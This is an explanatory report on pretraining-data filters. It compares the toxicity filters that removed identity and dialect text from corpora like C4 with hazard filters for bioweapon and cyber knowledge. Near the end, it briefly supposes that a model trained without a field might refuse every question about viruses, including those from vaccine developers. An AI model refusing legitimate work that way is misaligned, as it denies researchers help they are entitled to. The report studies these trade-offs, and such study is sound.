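# What toxicity filters' removal of identity content predicts for filters of hazardous knowledge in AI training data

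## How training-data filters work and how their errors are counted

A training-data filter is a program that removes some of the text from a language model's training data. Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that a filter meant to remove offensive text from one well-known collection also removed a good deal of legitimate writing about sexual orientation or in minority dialects of English. Developers now use similar tools to remove text about dangerous pathogens and may come to use them to remove text about hacking, which raises the question of how far the earlier filter's errors predict errors in the newer ones.

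In this report, a toxicity filter targets hateful, obscene or sexual text. A hazard filter targets text that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Toxicity filters became controversial because they also removed identity content, meaning text by or about people defined by sexual orientation, gender, ethnicity, religion or dialect.

### The pretraining corpus and why developers filter it

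A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Developers later tune the model's behaviour, for example so that it answers questions or declines some of them. The model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage, largely from web pages.

Programs have to filter training data because there is too much of it for any team of people to read. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), for example, was made from one monthly snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The English part of that snapshot held 1.1 billion documents. Dodge and colleagues counted 365 million documents, or 156 billion tokens, after cleaning.

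Much of the filtering is unrelated to harm. C4's rules removed pages with fewer than five sentences, lines without closing punctuation and pages of placeholder text. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) lists better data and less unwanted content as the usual motives for filtering, and most developers have both. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, and also removed sensitive personal information and sexual material. They plan to add detectors for specific harms. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card describes a hazard filter already in use. The company filtered the pretraining data of its downloadable gpt-oss models, with particular attention to biosecurity, by reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o.

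Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download and alter them. Hazard filters especially appeal to developers who publish weights, because knowledge that a model never learned is harder to bring back than knowledge that its developer suppressed afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

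Outsiders seldom learn much about these filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight types, from lists of banned websites to trained toxicity detectors. They found no mention of a filter for harmful content for ten of the models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer reports that did mention one often gave it only a sentence or two, without the code or data others would need to count its errors.

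### Blocklists and classifiers

Most filtering of training data relies on two tools. The simpler is the blocklist, a list of words whose presence in a document triggers removal or further review. C4's filter removed every document that contained even one listed word. The list was originally made to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocomplete. A false alarm in autocomplete removes only one suggestion, but in a training corpus it removes an entire page, which might be a court ruling or a medical leaflet.

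Blocklists take little compute to run and are easy to inspect, but a word's presence reveals little about how the document uses it. A paper on a vaccine and instructions for spreading the disease will both name the virus. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that the hazardous and benign parts of dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and that keyword rules cannot separate them. Adjacent material is legitimate text that shares its words or subject with the target, and is where a hazard filter will probably go wrong most often.

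The other tool is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely each document is to be of the unwanted kind. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier can in principle tell the vaccine paper from the instructions because it uses more than single words. How well it does so depends on the examples that people or other models labelled for it.

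Someone has to choose the classifier's threshold for removing text. A lower threshold catches more of the target but also removes more legitimate text. Chen and colleagues varied theirs and got a range of trade-offs between safety and usefulness. The over-aggressive settings did damage mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a low threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. Given enough training, it still suppresses the unwanted knowledge, but it removes more good text.

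Developers can also chain the tools, so that the blocklist screens every document and the classifier examines only those the blocklist flagged. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a chain for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Chaining saves computing power, and the classifier can clear legitimate documents that the blocklist flagged. But the chain misses hazardous documents that use none of the listed words, because they never reach the classifier.

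Both tools usually remove whole documents, which causes further errors. Rathi and Radford point out that a short unwanted passage often sits inside an otherwise harmless page. A document-level filter must either keep the passage or remove the whole page.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents, of which 100 are of the unwanted kind, and a filter that removes 135. The numbers are invented.

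| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate documents | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A true positive is an unwanted document that the filter removed, and a false positive is a legitimate document that it removed. The 135 removed documents together form the discard. Three rates describe the filter's performance, and each divides by a different total:

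- Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removed: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it removed: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of the discard that really was unwanted: 90 of 135, or about 67%.

Error rates are easy to confuse. "The filter is wrong 5% of the time" and "a third of what the filter removed was legitimate" are both fair descriptions of this table.

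The rates are tied together. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for the share of unwanted documents in the corpus. The filter removes a fraction r × p of the corpus correctly and a fraction f × (1 − p) by mistake. Precision is the correct part divided by the whole:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

With the figures above, that is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), which again gives 67%.

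A developer who reports only the share of documents a filter removes can also understate how much text it removes. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without its blocklist. The version without the blocklist holds 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The blocklist removed about 30 million of those documents, under 8%, but 42 billion of the tokens, or 21%. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

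### Why precision collapses when the target is rare

The formula implies that a hazard filter can have low precision because hazardous documents are rare. If the invented filter, with its 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, ran on a million documents of which one in a thousand was unwanted, it would remove 900 of the 1,000 unwanted documents and 49,950 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Its precision would fall from 67% to under 2%. For even half of the removed documents to be unwanted, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09%.

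In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a large web corpus, and it put 1.0% of the documents in its most severe class. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-graded 975 of those documents, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included domain-registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle chemicals. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 97% of the documents in the most severe class did not belong there, even though the classifier wrongly placed slightly fewer than 1% of all documents in that class.

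The re-grader's results are uncertain because it was itself a model, and because the documents it judged neither severe nor benign (more than a third) may have included many that a developer would want to remove. False positives also did little harm here, since Minder and colleagues mainly used the scores to decide where to insert short moral reflections into the training text. A false positive usually meant a needless comment on a harmless page, whereas a removal filter would have deleted the page.

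Their audit could not measure recall because they re-graded only documents that the classifier had already flagged. This gap is common because, when unwanted documents are rare, finding the ones a filter missed takes a lot of reading. In the invented million-document corpus, the filter misses 100 unwanted documents among the roughly 949,000 it keeps, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about 9,500 kept documents, on average, for each miss.

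A filter with low precision can still remove only a small share of the legitimate text. The hypothetical filter removes 5% of it whether its targets are common or rare. Losing that 5% evenly across every subject would do little damage to a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. The damage depends on which subjects the false positives are in, and an average rate doesn't show that.

The biology blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues shows how widely a filter's false-positive rate can vary with the type of text. The list flagged 8.4% of ordinary web pages, so its false-positive rate there was at most roughly 8% or 9%, assuming that true targets are rare on the web. On a test set made up mostly of biology papers, it caught 98% of the targets with a precision of 58%, which implies that it also flagged about half of the legitimate documents. Precision depends on how common targets are, and around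 four in ten documents in that test set were targets. If one web document in a hundred were a target, the list's precision on the web could not exceed 12%.

### What was removed, what the model lost, and who bears the loss

All of these rates describe which documents a filter removed. An auditor can determine this without training a model, either by comparing the corpus with and without the filter or by reading a sample of the discarded documents.

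Measuring what a model lost because of the removal is a separate and far more expensive task. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered, and compared their scores. Such comparisons are necessary because the amount of text removed may not match the amount of knowledge lost. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, could still produce some basic French, which it had learned from phrases scattered through English pages. Similarly, a model might keep a fair grasp of virology after a filter has removed most of the virology papers, or keep some of the hazardous knowledge that the filter was meant to prevent. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) describe how the remaining text still teaches part of the target subject, while a stricter filter removes more of both the target and the material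 around it. With a thinly documented subject, though, losing a few hundred pages might remove most of what the model would have learned.

Dodge and colleagues call the exclusion of minority text an allocational harm, meaning that a benefit reaches some groups and not others. They argue that models trained on such a corpus will work worse on text from and about minorities, for instance in translation or search. But they inferred the filter's effect from measurements of the corpus and did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered versions to check. A hazard filter would presumably most affect people who work closest to the filtered subjects, such as virologists, vaccine developers, chemical-safety officers and defenders of computer networks. They are few, so a model could perform badly on their work while its average score on a general test barely changed.

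## What audits of toxicity filters found in the removed text

Dodge and colleagues examined what C4's blocklist had removed after developers had already trained T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time, on the corpus. C4's creators had published the scripts that build the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues released C4 with and without the blocklist applied. The two versions are otherwise alike, so the blocklist must have removed any page that appears only in the version without it.

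### The subjects of the discarded pages

The team drew a random sample of 100,000 from the 30 million documents and used an algorithm to group them by vocabulary into 50 clusters, giving most weight to words that were frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics, and the paper's appendix also lists religion, gaming and infant care.

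The clusters don't show how much of the other 69% of the removed text was legitimate. The list also targets slurs, and some clusters consisted of hate speech, but Dodge and colleagues do not give its share. A cluster's label also describes only the bulk of its contents. An obscene rant about a video game would probably be grouped with the gaming pages, and a leaflet on contraception with the sexual ones. Clustering is a quick way to identify the subjects of the removed text, but someone would have to read documents to estimate the filter's error rate.

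Long pages fared worst. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. (These averages are a calculation from the published totals, not figures in the paper.)

A rule that removes a page for a single listed word would produce such a gap even if those words were scattered at random. If a listed word appeared on average once in every 10,000 words of ordinary prose, the chance that a page of n words contained at least one would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is about 4% for a page of 400 words, 13% for one of 1,400 and 63% for a court judgment or medical review of 10,000. Real vocabulary clusters by subject, and explicit stories can also be long, so chance probably explains only part of the gap in C4, and the totals alone cannot show how much.

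### Identity terms

To see whether the list fell harder on some groups, Dodge and colleagues searched the text for 22 identity terms covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Each was a search pattern loose enough to catch plurals and variant spellings. For each term they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between two events: a document mentions the term, and the blocklist removes the document. PMI compares how often two events occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

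PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P(mention) gives the removal rate among documents that mention the term, divided by the removal rate among all documents, which was about 7.6% for C4's blocklist. A term has a PMI of zero if the list removed documents mentioning it at exactly that rate. If the list had removed 30% of the documents mentioning a term, the ratio would be about 4 and the PMI, which is its natural logarithm, would be about 1.4.

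"Lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest values, above the racial and ethnic terms. The inclusion of "heterosexual" suggests that the problem with the list extended to terms for sexual orientation in general, including the majority's.

PMI measures only whether the filter removed documents containing a given word unusually often, not whether it should have removed them. "Lesbian" might score high simply because pornographic sites use the word as a category. Dodge and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 50 removed documents. They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

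Most of the sampled documents, then, were the kind of text the list was meant to catch. The list's precision was about 78% on removed pages that mention "lesbian" and 64% on those that mention "gay". Both figures are rough. The percentages suggest a sample of 50 documents for each word. If so, the 36% of "gay" pages that were wrongly removed has a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 50%. The figures also depend on one small team's judgment of what counted as offensive.

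The PMI values show that, across the whole corpus, the list removed pages about gay people far more often than other pages. Critics could also complain that it removed legitimate pages about gay people more often than other legitimate pages, but the evidence for this is weaker. It is very likely true, since the list removed an unusually large share of pages about gay people and about a third of those removed were legitimate, but the audit does not measure it. Calculating a false-positive rate requires a count of the legitimate pages that mention "gay" and stayed in C4, and the team did not read the kept pages to get one. Anyone who repeats the audit on a hazard filter, with pathogen names in place of identity terms, would also need to count the legitimate pages the filter kept.

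### Dialect

Dodge and colleagues also examined which varieties of English the blocklist removed. They considered it infeasible and ethically doubtful to guess an individual author's race, so they classified the writing instead. They used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates the probability that a document belongs to each of four varieties of English, and the team assigned each document to the most likely one.

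The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in a residual category. After filtering, 97.8% of C4 was White-aligned, 0.07% African American and 0.09% Hispanic-aligned. These shares are so small that the blocklist could remove 42% of the African American English in the corpus without noticeably changing its overall removal rate.

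It is unclear how much of that text was African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect model over C4 and showed a sample of the texts it selected to three native speakers with training in linguistics. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. With a sound classifier, the share would rise with the probability. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

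The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that a tweet-trained model labelled African American English, many of which were not in the dialect. The true rate for natural writing in the dialect could be higher or lower. The direction of the finding is better supported than its size. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 such documents in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a removal rate of 37%. They also ran a separate detector for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the dropped verb in "he running", and found that the blocklist lowered the frequency of every one.

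Some of the removals were what C4's creators intended. The native speakers more often judged text inappropriate for a model to produce when it came from the version without the blocklist than when it came from the filtered version. They still judged 29% of the filtered sample inappropriate, though the three speakers agreed little on this question, so that figure is rough. Many of those pages contained listed words that their writers had misspelled or masked with asterisks. The blocklist can therefore miss an obscene post with one letter changed, even though it removes a medical review for a single word.

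### Whether other filters do the same

C4's blocklist was crude even for its time, but most of the newer filters tested also disadvantage African American English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 model-based filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web documents in African American and White mainstream English, as labelled by the dialect model at a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower average scores, so a threshold would tend to remove more of them. The study did not measure actual removals, and the dialect model's mistakes affect the comparison. When the team used transcripts of spoken conversation instead, most filters scored them above song lyrics and tweets. Part of the difference in scores therefore seems to come from the kinds of writing in which the dialect mostly appears online.

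Filters that weren't built to detect toxicity can also remove identity content at higher rates. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined 12.8 million pairs of images and captions from DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text training sets. DataComp's standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its image and was not trained to detect toxic text. The filter keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. The study applied the same 22 search patterns to the captions and found that the filter excluded those with terms for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people at higher rates than the rest. The cause is uncertain, since captions with these terms may come from sites that describe their images badly.

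They set aside the patterns for "black" and "white" because most of the matching captions described clothes. If many web pages also use these words for the colors of objects, that may partly explain why the PMI values for racial terms in C4 are modest.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) also examined filters that don't target toxicity. Its ten filters scored writing quality or checked that a page was in English. The study collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' stated occupations, interests and locations, and compared how the filters treated other pages from the same sites. Several quality filters selected by subject. One was modelled on the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 and gave higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and links popular on Reddit. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages with this filter would remove 33%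 of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38% of those by news correspondents. One of the language checkers was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with northern Europe, partly because many of the East Asian pages mix English with another language.

Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages, so their evidence doesn't cover most of the groups in the C4 audit. It does show how much a filter's errors can vary with occupation, even without a list of forbidden words.

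Stranisci and Hardmeier made the most direct comparison for gender. They ran seven filters over five samples of about 103,000 web documents each, matched the people named in each sample to entries in the public database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions of them each filter would remove.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
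| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

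In each of the first five rows, a group of women lost the most, though for Perspective the difference is negligible. Losses under Hatebase, a list of mainly racial and misogynist slurs, varied by origin as well as gender. The two quality filters instead took more from men. The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. That may reassure a developer somewhat, but the figures count only mentions of people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, and in the toxicity rows a filter removes a sentence where C4's rule would remove the whole page.

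Filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate partly because they removed text their makers wanted removed, so the higher rate does not prove that a filter was wrong. Among Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women in the samples as a whole. Some of C4's removal of text containing the word "lesbian" was also what its makers wanted.

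The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, so a developer who replaces one with the other changes which pages are removed, both harmless and harmful. Quality filtering is no substitute for toxicity filtering, because the OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

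The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that check text while a chatbot is in use. C4's blocklist flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men.

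These percentages are far higher than any in the table because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. C4's list flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people in that group, which is not the share it would remove from the web at large. The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but its numbers don't fully support this. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, 3.5% against 5.7%, because its slurs include no transgender vocabulary. The clear increases for transgender people and women come from C4's list and the guardrails.

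Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students gave the same verdict on 85% of them, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The team had deliberately oversampled hard cases, sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% is not a reliable guide to the filters' precision. The students' reasons are perhaps more useful than the overall figure. They marked 76 sentences to keep as practical information. One of these, which the FastText classifier had flagged, describes how a clinician examines a wart.

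Later work supports Dodge and colleagues' general finding that filters, including those built for other purposes, remove text about different groups of people at different rates. It gives less support to any fixed ranking of which groups lose the most text. That depends on the word list, labelled examples or reference text used to build the filter, and a quality filter can remove more text about men where a toxicity filter removes more about women.

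### What the filtering did to models

Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would handle minority text badly. In 2021, two groups published experiments relevant to that prediction, though only one filtered training data from the start. The models are small and old by today's standards, so the results are of historical interest.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, which already lacked the blocklisted pages. They trained others from scratch on versions of C4 filtered again with Perspective, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 left 57% and 22%, respectively.

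Filtering reduced toxic output, but a much simpler method did better. The team gave each model harmless opening lines and generated 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one continuation scored as toxic fell from 44% for the ordinary model to 28%, 20% and 17% as the filter tightened. It fell to 5% when the ordinary model generated up to four continuations and a second classifier picked an inoffensive one. The team also tested PPLM, which steers a model's internal activity away from toxic text during generation. Combining methods produced the lowest scores.

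Welbl and colleagues measured the filters' effect on the models using loss, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 7% on C4's least toxic documents and by 34% on its most toxic. Overall, the filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size.

Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The team tested Wikipedia sentences about actors, which hardly anyone would find objectionable. The ordinary model predicted sentences about men and women almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among ethnic groups, the ordinary model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most. The ordinary model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than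 on White-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. These results are the closest thing in the literature to a test of the prediction about C4, though the filter was a classifier and its strictest setting removed far more of the corpus than the blocklist did.

Welbl and colleagues also warn that a filter can do damage that barely changes the loss. They proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a fraction ε of its samples, it cannot raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n. If a filter accepts one sample in ten and a document is 100 tokens long, the increase cannot exceed ln(10)/100, or about 0.023, even if the filter blocks every passage that mentions actresses. The proof covers output filtering, but they expect the same problem with filtered training data. So although a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, a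 small gap does little to show that a filter is unbiased.

Human raters agreed with automatic toxicity scores that the treated models were less toxic on average, but after strong filtering, most of the outputs that still scored high were false alarms. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score would increasingly have been removing mentions of gay people.

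*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), often cited alongside this work, tested four treatments on GPT-2 after OpenAI had trained it, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. The treatments were further training on harmless text, PPLM, GeDi (which adjusts the model's word choices using a smaller model), and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. The paper measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. Before treatment, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. After GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

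The paper attributes the bias to the labels. All four treatments depend on comments that people had marked toxic or harmless. Annotators who don't know African American English tend to mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse names the minority it attacks. A classifier trained on such comments learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. This explanation applies just as well to a classifier that filters training data, so the paper is indirect evidence about such filters, though it didn't test any. The explanation does not apply to C4's blocklist, which used no labelled examples and made errors because it ignored context.

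Filtering also made models worse at recognizing toxicity, and this effect has drawn the most interest since. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity detector on top of each model's internal representations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell modestly, from 0.78 with the ordinary model to 0.73 with the strictly filtered one. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes the same trade-off. Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. Later fine-tuning reduced such effects of data selection but did not eliminate them.

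A developer who wants a model to moderate comments might therefore keep toxic text in its training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) suggests that this can also help a developer who wants a model to write politely. The paper compares models trained on corpora with increasing amounts of toxic text. As the amount rose, the models became better at classifying toxicity, and their internal representation of it became less entangled with other features, which should make it easier to suppress without disturbing them. Consistent with this, the models that had seen more toxic text wrote more of it at first but responded better to detoxification afterwards.

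The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare models at different stages. Filtering lowers toxicity in what a model writes straight after pretraining. But if the developer is going to detoxify the model anyway, as nearly all now do, some exposure to toxic text in pretraining may improve the final model. Too much toxic text made the models harder to steer again, and the 2025 study left the best amount as an open question. The study covered only toxicity, and its authors suggest testing whether the result holds for other kinds of unwanted text.

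## Which lessons carry over to bioweapon and cyber filters

Critics who cite C4's blocklist as a warning about hazard filters are arguing from precedent. Their argument implies five things about any new hazard filter, each of which someone with access to the filter and the model could check:

1. The filter removes adjacent material, such as vaccine research, at well above its average rate.
2. It also removes non-technical text that only mentions the subject, such as news about an epidemic.
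3. Nobody measures the errors in the discard unless they have to.
4. The trained model does worse on adjacent material.
5. The model also becomes worse at recognising the hazardous subject, or at refusing to help with it.

C4 supports some of these lessons better than others. Dodge and colleagues measured what was removed from C4 but not how the removals affected models. The idea that filtering weakens a model's ability to recognize the filtered content comes from later experiments on toxicity.

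### Why a hazard filter might repeat the errors

Most of the words that mark a document as dangerous biology are also routine in ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist by having a language model extract about 6,000 key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A virologist working on a vaccine could hardly write a paper without using several of these terms. The documents accompany the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close enough to hazardous knowledge to stand in for it in tests.

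Their rule flags a document only if it contains two or more listed terms, which spares most short pages that use one in passing. It does much less for long documents. Suppose again that listed terms turn up at random, once in every 10,000 words. The number of terms in a document of n words then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = n/10,000, and the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

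Under the two-term rule, the chance of being flagged is 0.08% for a 400-word page and 26% for a 10,000-word paper. Under C4's one-word rule, the same assumption gave 4% and 63%. The two-term rule flags fewer documents of every length, but it raises the paper's chance of being flagged from 16 times the page's to over 300 times. Real terms cluster by subject, so the exact figures mean little. Still, research papers are long, and requiring a second term lowers their chance of being flagged proportionally less than it does for shorter documents.

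News is at risk for a related reason. During an epidemic, stories about school closures, oil prices and cancelled sports fixtures all name the disease. A classifier should distinguish these stories from laboratory science, but it can learn to do so only from its training examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on biology documents labelled by experts and general text labelled by a language model. A newspaper story about an outbreak shares its vocabulary with the biology documents and its style with the general text, and their filter did remove some pages about the economic effects of COVID-19.

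Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier that checks conversations for nuclear-weapons misuse. Some of the exchanges it flagged were harmless discussions of current events, and a second step cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A filter that evaluates each web page separately has no such step. Anthropic also concluded that the grey areas of real conversation are hard to capture with synthetic data.

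Developers have several reasons not to examine the text their filters remove. Reading it takes experts' time, and problems don't show up on the usual benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues judged their filters' recall sufficient because the filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling so much text is hard. A low score on the WMDP questions suggests that a filter removed enough, but a filter that removed all of biology would also produce a low score.

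Secrecy also makes hazard filters harder to audit. Outsiders could audit C4 because its creators had published the scripts that build it. But a hazard filter that works collects the most dangerous text in the corpus in one place, and publishing that collection would help the people the filter is meant to hinder. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they removed as a precaution, though they explain that they could be "relatively transparent" about their data and results because they targeted only proxy knowledge. A company that filters out actual hazardous knowledge has less room to be transparent.

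O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both read samples of what their filters had flagged, so the prediction that nobody will look at what filters remove is already false if taken literally. A more useful prediction is that developers won't publish an error rate for the removed data.

Removing virology from a model's training data should reduce its knowledge of virology, other things being equal. But developers also replace the documents they remove. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it held as many documents as the unfiltered one. With the milder of their two filters, O'Brien and colleagues kept the share of scientific text about the same by refilling the last stage of training with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Such replacement could maintain a model's average biology score while the model loses facts that appeared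 only in the removed papers. The prediction that filtering reduces knowledge is therefore safest for narrow subjects, and a broad biology exam might not confirm it.

The lesson about recognition seems least likely to carry over. Heavy toxicity filtering made models worse at spotting abuse, but O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies only to propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Propensities don't require precise knowledge, since a model can be abusive using words it learned from harmless pages. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, so a filter has a better chance of removing them completely.

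Rathi and Radford explain how a model might still refuse questions about a field it was never trained on. It only has to distinguish text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't. In their experiments with medicine as the unwanted field, removing individual tokens made refusals easier to teach, though removing whole documents made them harder. Their explanation also implies that a model unfamiliar with a whole field will have trouble telling its branches apart, which they confirmed. Such a model might refuse every question about viruses, including those from vaccine developers.

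### What the two kinds of filter share

Both kinds of filter use vocabulary as a stand-in for harm. This is obvious for a blocklist, but the evidence for classifiers is indirect. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of names associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, scored documents by how densely those names occurred, and combined the scores with their best classifier. The combination did not consistently beat the classifier alone, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that the names would have caught.

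Classifiers can also make mistakes that keyword lists cannot. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* points out that keyword matching is better suited to removing specific facts, while model-based filters can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. An overly broad hazard classifier might remove an essay on biosecurity policy that contains no technical terms.

Like C4's filter, the hazard filters of O'Brien and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues remove whole documents. C4's over-removal looks like carelessness, because the corpus's creators borrowed their word list from a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues, however, write that they "erred on the side of over-filtering" to miss fewer target documents. A deliberate choice is easier to defend than an oversight. It may also be harder to change, because a developer who expected false positives is unlikely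 to revise the filter when a critic finds some.

### Where the comparison is weaker

Defenders of hazard filters can reply that a missed bioweapon document may do far more harm than a missed insult. If it does, a developer should accept more false positives for each miss avoided and set a lower threshold for removing documents. This is a good reason to tolerate the errors that the precedent predicts, but a lower threshold also produces more of them.

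The rarity of hazardous text has a similar effect, because a filter's precision falls as its targets become rarer. Judging by the clusters in the C4 audit, the largely sexual pages that the blocklist removed made up a little over 2% of the pages it screened. Instructions for making a bioweapon must be far rarer.

A broad definition of the target can hide this. O'Brien and colleagues counted any document with the relevant proxy knowledge as a target, so removing a harmless virology paper could count as a success. That was reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering works at all, but a vaccine researcher would count the same removal as a loss. A precision figure means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

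Expert labels are the one difference that could make hazard filters more accurate than toxicity filters. Annotators often mistake a dialect they don't speak for abuse, whereas a virologist who labels virology papers knows the field. But good labels are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for WMDP's datasets and questions, and not every developer has suitable labels.

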